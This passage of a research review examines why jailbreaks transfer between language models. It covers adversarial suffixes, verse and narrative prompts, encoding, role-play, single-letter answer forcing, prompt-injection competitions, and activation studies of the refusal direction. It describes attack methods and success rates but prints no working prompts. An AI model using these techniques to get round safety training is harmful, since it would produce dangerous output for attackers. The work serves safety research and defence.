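One suffix worked for nearly half of the requests on GPT-3.5 but for fewer than one in fifty on Claude 2. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies may have contributed to the high success rates on GPT-3.5. The suffixes succeeded almost every time on several open models that were not used in the search.

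Some models in the table were weaker than others, but success also depended partly on the combination of suffix and target. Switching from the Vicuna suffixes to the mixed one raised the success rate on Claude Instant 1 by 35 percentage points but lowered the rate on GPT-4 by 5. Differences in prompt strength and target weakness alone don't explain these opposite changes.

### Suffixes and the type of safety training

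Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They reported how much a suffix raised the attack success rate. Using the same source models as Zou and colleagues, they found some transfer to Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B. For Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero.

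Most of the models that resisted had safety training that used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. These models were Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. The other models had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, though one of them, OpenChat 3.5, also resisted some of the suffixes.

Meade and colleagues then trained three models by imitation, all starting from the base version of Llama 2 7B. One learned from the replies of the official Llama 2 7B chat model. Without an attack, it gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with none for the official model. Yet the search quickly found suffixes that worked on it, while the official model remained hard to attack. The two models differed in their resistance to suffixes even though they had the same base model and refused plain requests about equally often.

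The failures to transfer are harder to interpret. Suffixes made on Llama 2 13B raised its own attack success rate by only 4 points on average, so testing them on other models cannot show much about transfer. Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The two models may have had different weaknesses, or the search may have found very few weaknesses in either. The researchers say they are not claiming that transferable suffixes are impossible for such models, only that this method does not find them reliably.

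### Human-written prompts on commercial models

Readable prompts can still jailbreak commercial models that have had preference training. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. They used the providers' default safety settings and did not adapt the poems to any model.

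On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano gave none. Fifteen of the models gave unsafe replies to at least 70% of the poems, and four models did so for 10% or fewer.

Bisconti and colleagues also had a language model turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse and compared the replies with those to the plain versions. Across all models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 8% to 43%. It rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but by only 3 for Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose. A model's vulnerability was more closely related to its developer than to its size.

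The researchers wrote the original poems without a particular model in mind, so the test had no source model and did not measure transfer in the strict sense. The results do fit the explanation based on shared prompt features, since one unusual form of request got past many models and its success rate depended heavily on the target. The same team's *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that a set of 40 narrative prompts had some success on every model family tested, again without adaptation.

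Public competitions do provide source models, because participants write attacks against a particular target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models from eight developers. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, some through direct chat and others through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. This task differs somewhat from getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

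More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have similar weaknesses. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and the weakest models were vulnerable to attacks taken from almost any other model. Ball and colleagues found a similar one-way pattern between Llama 3.2 and Qwen using suffixes.

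The organisers took the high overall transfer rate to suggest "underlying shared vulnerabilities". This describes how the models behave, but not necessarily how they work inside. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later competition, also warns that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make transfer look more common than it is. An attack developed this way in effect has several source models.

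### From open models to closed ones

Wu, Wang and colleagues (*JailBound*, 2026) developed attacks using the open model Qwen2.5-14B. These attacks succeeded in 21% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 41% to 61% on six open models. The researchers mention filters, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the variation, but say their experiments do not isolate any of these. They do not infer that the models share a weakness in how they refuse.

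Part of the variation among the open models existed before any transfer took place. Wu and colleagues began with readable jailbreak prompts written by a language model, and optimised them on Qwen2.5-14B. The starting prompts already worked some of the time on the other models:

| Target model | Starting prompts | After optimisation on Qwen2.5-14B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 |
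| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 |
| Yi 6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 |

The final rates differ by up to 19 points, but the gains differ by only about 8, and with 169 prompts some of the difference in gains could be chance. The two models with the highest final rates were also the easiest to jailbreak at the start. The two Qwen models, from the same developer as the source model, gained about as much as the others. Their gains should have been larger if shared ancestry helped jailbreaks transfer, or if the competition's finding about models from the same developer applied here.

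The strength of an attack on its source model was also a poor guide to transfer. Wu and colleagues made two versions of each attack, and the version that did worse on Qwen2.5-14B did better on every other model. (The rates above are averages of the two.)

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that prompts simulating an earlier conversation, developed on one open model, transferred to closed models at high rates without adaptation. The rate of transfer from open to closed models therefore varies considerably with the kind of attack.

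### Large and small models

Size alone does not predict transfer well. In the *ContextualJailbreak* tests, the largest open model was much less vulnerable than the others to prompts found on smaller or different models. But vulnerability did not fall steadily with size, and it also seemed to depend on the model's family and safety training. The 2025 competition found no consistent relationship between robustness and capability. GPT-4.5, which its organisers describe as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

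Bisconti and colleagues report the opposite tendency, with smaller models refusing more often than larger ones from the same developer, but their results show it in only some model families. They suggest that a small model may not understand a metaphor well enough to find the harmful request in it. In the set of 1,200 prompts, unsafe replies rose with size within the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% to 3.7% to 6.1%. Among OpenAI's open models, however, the 20B version gave unsafe replies to 23% of the prompts and the 120B version to 9%. The smaller Qwen and Llama 4 models also did worse than the larger ones.

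In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) studied transfer from large models to small ones. They made jailbreaks on three large models, including a 70B version of Llama 3, and tried them on six models with 125 million to about 1 billion parameters. Transfer was partial and depended on the small model and the attack method.

OPT-125M was among the small models on which transfer was most noticeable, but it is a base model with no safety training, so its unsafe replies do not show that a jailbreak bypassed a safety mechanism. This matters less for Cai and colleagues' purpose, because they use small models to screen prompts before a large model answers them. A few unsafe replies out of 20 are enough to make a prompt suspect.

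### How researchers count successes

A transfer rate depends partly on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Meade and colleagues criticise an earlier method that counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. A reply can lack these phrases and still be useless or harmless.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to develop attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried each one on the other three. In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. In the revised version, the judge also had to label the reply harmful, and by that standard only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks succeeded on another generation. Counting all non-refusals had overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

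The revised figures show little sign of harmful transfer between generations. Overall, the transferred attacks produced harmful replies no more often than plain requests with no jailbreak, which did so in 4.6% to 11.3% of cases, although the two sets of prompts were different. A study of refusal also needs the discarded measure, the share of attacks that avoid a refusal, because it is still relevant to the models' internals. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, between 44% and 52% of transferred attacks avoided a refusal. A model may fail to refuse because a jailbreak has disrupted its refusal mechanism, or because it has misread the request, and several of Mitra's attacks put the request into a code.

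Even a stricter judge can be unreliable. A larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies that Mitra's judge had labelled harmful, leaving about a quarter in dispute. Across all 52 replies in the sample, the two models' chance-corrected agreement on harmfulness was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect, though this statistic tends to be low when nearly all the replies fall into one category, as they did here.

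Bisconti and colleagues used three models to judge the replies and checked a sample of the verdicts against human ratings, and the two agreed strongly. However, they defined unsafe replies broadly, to include willing engagement with a harmful request as well as practical instructions.

The number of attempts also matters. A chat model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

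$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. Testing each prompt once may therefore miss weaknesses that a persistent attacker would find. Zou and colleagues counted an attack on PaLM 2 as successful if any of eight replies to a request was harmful, but they used only one reply per request from the GPT and Claude models, so the PaLM 2 figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

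Cai and colleagues collected up to 35 replies per prompt and found that this made little difference to their transfer rate. But that rate is an average over the replies, so there is no reason to expect it to rise with more replies. The proportion of prompts with at least one harmful reply could still have risen substantially.

Selecting the best attacks raises the figures further. In Zou and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5's rate rises from 47.4% for one suffix to 86.6% when success with any suffix counts. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* gives results by developer and model size only for the ten most successful of its 40 prompts. The 2025 competition's organisers built a benchmark from attacks that had already worked. With one attack per task, the tested models broke rules in 20% to 60% of tasks, and with ten attacks, most models broke them in close to 100%. These figures help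 show whether an attacker will eventually succeed, but they do not show how often a typical jailbreak transfers.

Researchers also disagree about which attacks to count when calculating transfer rates. The competition counts only attacks that succeeded on the source model, while Mitra counts all attacks developed on it, whether or not they succeeded. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 itself and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even if every success on Gemma 4 came from an attack that had worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of the working attacks transferred, which is still low but three times the published 2.4%.

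### Filters around closed models

Even with better counting, results from closed systems can reflect filters outside the model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website appeared to block some prompts before the model processed them, whereas the API did not. The same suffix could therefore fail on the website and succeed through the API, even with the same model.

Meade and colleagues mostly left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their analysis because they did not know what filters or system prompts OpenAI was using, or whether it had already patched the models against known suffixes. Patching was plausible because Zou and colleagues had told the companies about their results before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference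 came from the models themselves.

These safeguards usually make transfer look rarer than it would be on the model alone. They can also make models look misleadingly similar, because the same prompts will fail on two products with similar filters even if the models inside them refuse in quite different ways. The large differences Bisconti and colleagues found between developers are therefore differences between systems with their default protections, and only partly between models.

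### What the pattern of transfer can establish

Despite these problems, the tests establish that transfer is common but uneven. Different teams have found it with suffixes and readable prompts, on open and closed models, and under several methods of judging. Rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, and attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in reverse.

The cause is much harder to identify from success rates. Suppose that researchers try jailbreaks from every source model $i$ on every target model $j$. They can divide each success rate into four parts:

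$$p_{ij} = m + s_i + w_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the average transfer rate over all pairs, $s_i$ is how much stronger than average the jailbreaks from source $i$ are, and $w_j$ is how much weaker than average target $j$ is. The remainder, $c_{ij}$, is specific to that pair. Similarity between two models should appear mainly in $c_{ij}$. Strong jailbreaks and weak targets can produce high transfer rates and large differences between the two directions of transfer even if $c_{ij}$ is zero for every pair.

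Most of the published figures do not isolate this remainder. Wu and colleagues used one source model, so they could not separate the effect of a target's weakness from the effect of its similarity to the source. The poetry test had no source model. The 2025 competition is more informative, because its organisers compared many sources and targets and found similar weaknesses in models from the same developer. But models from the same developer are alike in many ways, so this result does not show which kind of similarity explains the shared weaknesses.

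Angell and colleagues ran a more direct test with 20 models and 33 jailbreak strategies. They measured how similar the models are internally and checked whether jailbreaks transfer most between the most similar pairs.

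## Analyses of what successful prompts have in common

A jailbreak could transfer between two different models if it exploited a weakness that the usual safety training leaves in both. Wei and colleagues developed this explanation in 2023. They predicted where safety training should fail, based on how developers train chat models, and wrote prompts to exploit each predicted failure. The models they tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3) are now obsolete, but the reasoning applies to any model trained in a similar way.

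### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

The first failure, which Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives", is a conflict between a model's training goals. A prompt can create such a conflict by attaching a harmless-looking instruction, such as one about the wording of the reply, to a harmful request. Training penalises the model for ignoring harmless instructions, and once it has obeyed this one, a refusal may no longer be a natural way to continue.

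Control prompts supported this account. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to seven of 32 requests when the prompt dictated an agreeable opening, but to only two when it dictated a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight requests, while the reversed rules worked on none.

The second failure, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. The researchers tested this with requests written in a standard text encoding. These are the attack success rates for that method and for a role-play prompt then popular online:

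| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused the encoded requests. Most of its replies were neither refusals nor answers, apparently because it could not decode them. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request when it was placed inside a role-play prompt, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to reject any prompt in that style.

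Prompts that exploit the two failures should transfer differently. Conflicts between goals come from the training objective, which may reward a model for staying close to its base version while it learns to refuse. Prompts that create such a conflict should work on most models trained this way, except those whose developers have trained against that style of prompt. Prompts that exploit a gap in safety training should transfer only to models that can read the unusual form, such as a cipher, and have not learned to refuse requests written in it. Angell and colleagues' finding that persona prompts transfer more than ciphers fits these predictions, since nearly any chat model can adopt a persona.

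### What happens as models improve

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. The conflict in the training objective would remain, and the gaps in safety training might widen, because a more capable model can read more kinds of input and developers would have to extend safety training to all of them.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports the part of this argument about reading ability. It measures how much different jailbreaks degrade answers from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models on five benchmarks. Complex ciphers greatly degraded the weaker models' answers, and the loss shrank gradually as capability increased. Role-play and similar prompts caused little loss from Sonnet 4 onwards, and adversarial suffixes caused almost no loss at any capability level. These figures measure only answer quality, so they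 do not show whether stronger models refuse ciphers less often.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), by contrast, predicts that a human attacker of fixed ability will succeed less often as models become more capable. The researchers used language models as attackers and related their success to the difference in capability between attacker and target. Their prediction assumes that future safety training follows the median trend among the models they tested, some of which had much looser safeguards than others. It also concerns how hard jailbreaks are to find, and a prompt that took a long time to find could still transfer widely.

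### Safety training and the first few tokens

Part of Wei and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this to what safety training changes. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. More than 96% of each chat model's replies began with a stock refusal phrase.

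The base models also became much safer when they were given the opening words of a refusal to continue. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for the Llama 2 base model, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for the Gemma base model. Both models had evidently learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows a refusal. Safety training could therefore work by making the first words of a refusal more likely and changing little else.

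To see whether the chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far each had moved from its base model at every position in a harmful reply:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \;\|\; \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful reply before position $k$, and each $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful reply had begun, the chat models continued it much as their base models would have. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama 2 7B went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time, but it almost never did so when it began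 the reply itself.

This shortcut is possible because the probability of a whole reply is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\times \pi(y_2, y_3, \ldots \mid x, y_1)$$

Training can make harmful replies very rare just by making harmful openings rare, even if the model would still almost always continue from such an opening. The usual training data does little to correct this. People who write example replies do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies, and a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces the harmful openings that would lower its score.

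Different developers apply similar methods to base models that have all learned from human text how refusals and agreements usually continue, so their models could acquire the same weakness independently. Any input that made a model likely to open its response by agreeing would then work on all of these models. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that would produce such openings.

However, shallow safety training explains why an agreeable opening is enough, but not why the same gibberish produces one in two different models. Qi and colleagues found shallow safety training in Llama 2 7B, and a suffix attack succeeded on 37% to 66% of their requests, depending on the test set. Yet when Meade and colleagues generated suffixes using the same source models as Zou and colleagues, the suffixes had no effect on Llama 2 7B on average. Shallow training may make a model easier to break without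 making it vulnerable to another model's suffixes.

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the example reply began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then changed to a refusal. The rest used ordinary refusals. After this training, supplying a five-token harmful opening succeeded only 3% of the time. The suffix attack's success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one test set and from 66% to 19% on another. Shallow training therefore seems to explain much of the suffixes' success, but not all of it. Some of the improvement may have come simply from more safety training, since half of the cases were ordinary refusals.

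More recent work shows that the depth of safety training depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the training examples in stages. On three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. If developers adopt such methods, prompts that work by changing the opening of the reply should transfer less often.

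A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a reply, and read the model's activations at those tokens. The longer a harmful reply had continued, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. Shallow safety training may therefore leave a model able to recognise harm deep into a reply while doing little to make it stop.

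### Requiring a single-letter answer

An instruction to answer with a single letter leaves no room for the usual opening of a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests the effect of this instruction on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers presented each question both as multiple choice, with an instruction to give only the letter of the answer, and as an open question without the options. They sampled ten open replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen.

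The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those they often refused in open-ended form. They chose the correct answer about as often for questions they had refused in open-ended form as for those they had not, so the refusals did not reflect missing knowledge.

To find out which part of the format mattered, the researchers kept the options and varied the instructions. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when it could choose a letter. When Llama was told only that the question was multiple-choice, the probability that its response would open with a refusal stayed at 34% to 52%. Adding a requirement to answer with a single letter reduced it from about 50% to about 5%. Three wordings gave similar results, and Qwen responded to the requirement in the same way.

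The multiple-choice format also made activations less similar to the refusal direction. At layer 11 of Llama, activations for open questions that it usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The two formats differed in both the instruction and the answer options, so both may have contributed to the shift.

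The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the components within each layer that carry information from one token to another. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though refusal remained unlikely even without the ten heads.

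The internal results are much weaker for Qwen. Its activations were close to perpendicular to the refusal direction in both formats, it had refused few questions to begin with, and disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusal. The two models behave alike, but almost all the evidence about the mechanism comes from the other model. A single letter also reveals less than an explanation, which may partly explain why models refuse less.

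### Suffixes as meaningful features

Adversarial suffixes could have a similar explanation if, despite looking like gibberish, they contain something that models have learned to recognise. The researchers behind *Unleashing the Unseen* tested this by making suffixes from harmless data. They collected harmless replies in two styles, verse and a structured point-by-point format, and searched for suffixes that would make a model reply in each style. They then appended the suffixes to 520 harmful requests:

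| Style of the harmless replies | Attack success rate on Llama 2 7B | Attack success rate on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verse | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| Structured points | 67.8% | 88.3% |

The suffix for structured replies jailbroke Llama 2 almost as often as one from Zou and colleagues' method, which succeeded 77% of the time in the same tests. So a suffix can overcome refusal even if the search for it used no harmful text. But a suffix can also strongly influence style without overcoming refusal. The verse suffix made Llama 2 answer harmless prompts in verse nearly 90% of the time but never jailbroke it.

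The researchers also ran the test in reverse, making suffixes from harmful replies and appending them to harmless prompts. Some of these suffixes gave the replies a recognisable style, such as constant repetition or programming content. Others had no effect on style that the researchers could identify, so they may have worked in some other way.

Neither test measured transfer between models. The paper uses "transferability" to mean that a suffix works on new prompts within one model. Separately built models could plausibly share a familiar style of reply, but for a suffix to transfer between them, they would also have to associate the same string of tokens with that style.

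In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that successful suffixes, whatever their content, act mainly by influencing the last tokens of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Suffixes that worked on more requests had a stronger influence there, and weakening this influence at least halved the attack success rate with little harm to ordinary performance. This fits with Qi and colleagues' emphasis on how a reply opens. It may also help explain Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity in meaning between requests only weakly predicts whether a suffix will work on both. Here too, "universal" refers to many requests rather than many models.

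### One cause at two levels

An explanation based on prompts does not rule out a shared refusal mechanism, because a prompt has to act on something inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single-letter requirement conflicts with the goal of refusing, and the multiple-choice format that includes it keeps activation along the refusal direction low. These could describe the same event, first in terms of the prompt and then in terms of the model's activations. If another model failed in the same way on both descriptions, there would be no need to choose between a shared prompt feature and a shared mechanism.

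Success rates can help separate the two explanations once we allow for the average strength of each prompt. The earlier division of transfer rates into four parts also works with prompts in place of source models, so that prompt $k$ succeeds on model $j$ at the rate

$$p_{kj} = m + a_k + w_j + d_{kj}$$

where $a_k$ is how much stronger than average the prompt is, $m$ and $w_j$ are again the overall average and the model's weakness, and $d_{kj}$ is the remainder. If two models have similar remainders across many prompts, they share something that average strength and weakness do not explain.

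Wei and colleagues' results for the role-play prompt and the encoded requests give large remainders. For role-play, they are +31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, +4 for GPT-4 and −35 for Claude v1.3. Two prompts are far too few for a real test, but these results show why remainders need careful interpretation. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoding, and Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against role-play. Two models with the same ability to read encoded text and the same gaps in safety training would have similar remainders even if they refused by different mechanisms.

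Agreement that remains after this correction is evidence against the simplest prompt explanation, in which only strong prompts and weak targets matter. It is still consistent with the fuller account from Wei and colleagues, which allows for differences in skills and training. Chang and colleagues also remove the average effects of prompt templates, but they reduce this ambiguity by comparing models with the same data and safety training.

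Studies of the internals of models that fail on the same prompts give more direct evidence. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a small change in prompt layout that made both Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B more likely to continue a harmful text than to refuse. They identified attention heads that make the jailbreak less likely to succeed ("safety heads") and others that make it more likely to succeed ("continuation heads"). Amplifying three continuation heads in Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on one test set from 16% to 64%, while amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 4%. This is close to what one would expect if two training goals conflicted.

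The safety heads had different functions in Llama 2 and Qwen. To separate recognising harm from the tendency to refuse, Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge requests by giving an accepting reply to harmful ones and a refusing reply to harmless ones. Disabling the safety heads in Llama 2 reduced its detection of harmful requests from 89% to 52%, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. Disabling Qwen's safety heads changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold reduced detection from 97% to 45%, apparently because the model refused when it should have given the accepting reply.

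The same prompt feature thus worked against two models whose safety heads function differently. In this case, a shared prompt feature explains transfer better than a shared mechanism does. However, the evidence covers only one kind of jailbreak on two small models, and both models showed the same general competition between continuing and refusing. Whether they share a mechanism depends partly on how finely one describes it.

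In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found more agreement between models. They put 385 harmful requests into 18 languages in four ways, including ordinary translation, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The four methods ranked similarly on all three models, although the success rates differed. For ordinary translation into the languages with the least training data, the average success rate was about 80% on Llama, 55% on Qwen and 35% on Aya. These rates count every reply that was not a refusal, so they may include useless answers.

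The activations pointed to two separate problems with translated requests. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal. In some of the languages with the least data, harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated in the first place. Prompts that share the use of a language poorly covered by safety training can therefore succeed through at least two different internal failures. Both failures appeared in all three models, which is compatible with a common mechanism that receives too weak a signal. However, across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya, but with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen.

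Different jailbreaks may also succeed for different reasons within one model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the results on five open models. They trained classifiers to predict from a prompt's final activation whether the prompt would succeed. When the training data included the methods being tested, accuracy was at least 70% on every model and above 80% on three of them. On a method left out of the training data, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing.

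Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different internal features. But a classifier could also do well on familiar methods just by recognising which method a prompt uses and learning how often that method works, which would not help with a new method. Measuring how far a jailbreak moves activations along the refusal direction avoids this problem, because researchers can compute that direction from requests that contain no jailbreaks.

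## Activation measurements of how jailbreaks affect refusal

Arditi and colleagues measured how one adversarial suffix affected activation along the refusal direction in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Later studies have covered thousands of suffixes and several other kinds of jailbreak, but most examine each model separately, so they provide only indirect evidence about transfer between models.

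### How a suffix lowers activation along the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and gave it each one three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes were a control, since adding any text might change the activations. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

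Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the researchers could trace the drop to particular components. The distance that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ extends along the refusal direction is a sum of contributions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x} = \sum_c \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{o}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the activation. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contributions. The heads normally attend mainly to the instruction, which contains the harmful content, but much of their attention moved to the suffix when it was present.

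This suggests that the suffix works by diverting the attention of the heads that would otherwise detect harm. However, the researchers observed the heads without intervening on them, and they note that they analyzed only one model and one suffix.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a similar account on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. In 1,000 of the successful attacks, they then blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. The attacks consistently failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens just before the reply, while blocking other paths stopped only some of them. The path mattered even when the researchers themselves supplied an agreeable opening for the reply, so the suffixes did more than produce that opening.

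They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instruction. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, the failed attack succeeded in most cases. In this model, then, the attention outputs at those few tokens are necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient. But the copied outputs contain much more than the refusal direction, so the experiment does not show that the direction alone is responsible.

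The suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the last template token as other added text, including human-written jailbreak instructions. With the suffixes present, the harmful instruction's contribution almost disappeared. Readable jailbreaks therefore probably rely less on redirecting attention, even if they also lower activation along the refusal direction.

### Three measurements for each request and suffix

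Ball and colleagues looked for measurements that predict whether a suffix made for one request will work on others. They used Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. On each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model. A judge model decided which replies counted as jailbroken, and it agreed with a human assistant on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

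Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the model's refusal direction, $\mathbf{a}_i$ the activation at the end of request $i$, and $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ the activation after suffix $j$ has been added. The refusal connectivity of a request is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before any suffix is present:

$$s_i = \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces this:

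$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

A positive push means that the suffix has moved the activation away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the distance that the activation has moved in every other direction. To calculate it, the researchers remove the part of each activation that lies along $\mathbf{v}$, written $\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a})$, and measure the distance between the remainders:

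$$\delta_{ij} = \left\lVert \left(\mathbf{a}_{ij} - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}_{ij})\right) - \left(\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}_i)\right)\right\rVert, \qquad \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and that the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. A request has the activation $(6, 2)$, and adding a suffix changes it to $(2, 5)$. The refusal connectivity of the request is 6. The suffix reduces the component along the refusal direction to 2, so the push is $6 - 2 = 4$. Removing that component leaves $(0, 2)$ before the suffix and $(0, 5)$ after it, so the orthogonal shift is $5 - 2 = 3$. The activation has moved a total distance of 5, since $4^2 + 3^2 = 5^2$.

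In two dimensions, an orthogonal shift can occur along only one line. A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the orthogonal shift combines all but one of them into a single distance. Two suffixes with the same orthogonal shift may therefore have moved the activations in quite different directions.

### Which measurements predict success

The averages across layers resemble those of Arditi and colleagues. In each model, the three least successful suffixes barely reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, while the three most successful reduced it greatly.

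Ball and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how the three measurements relate to the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

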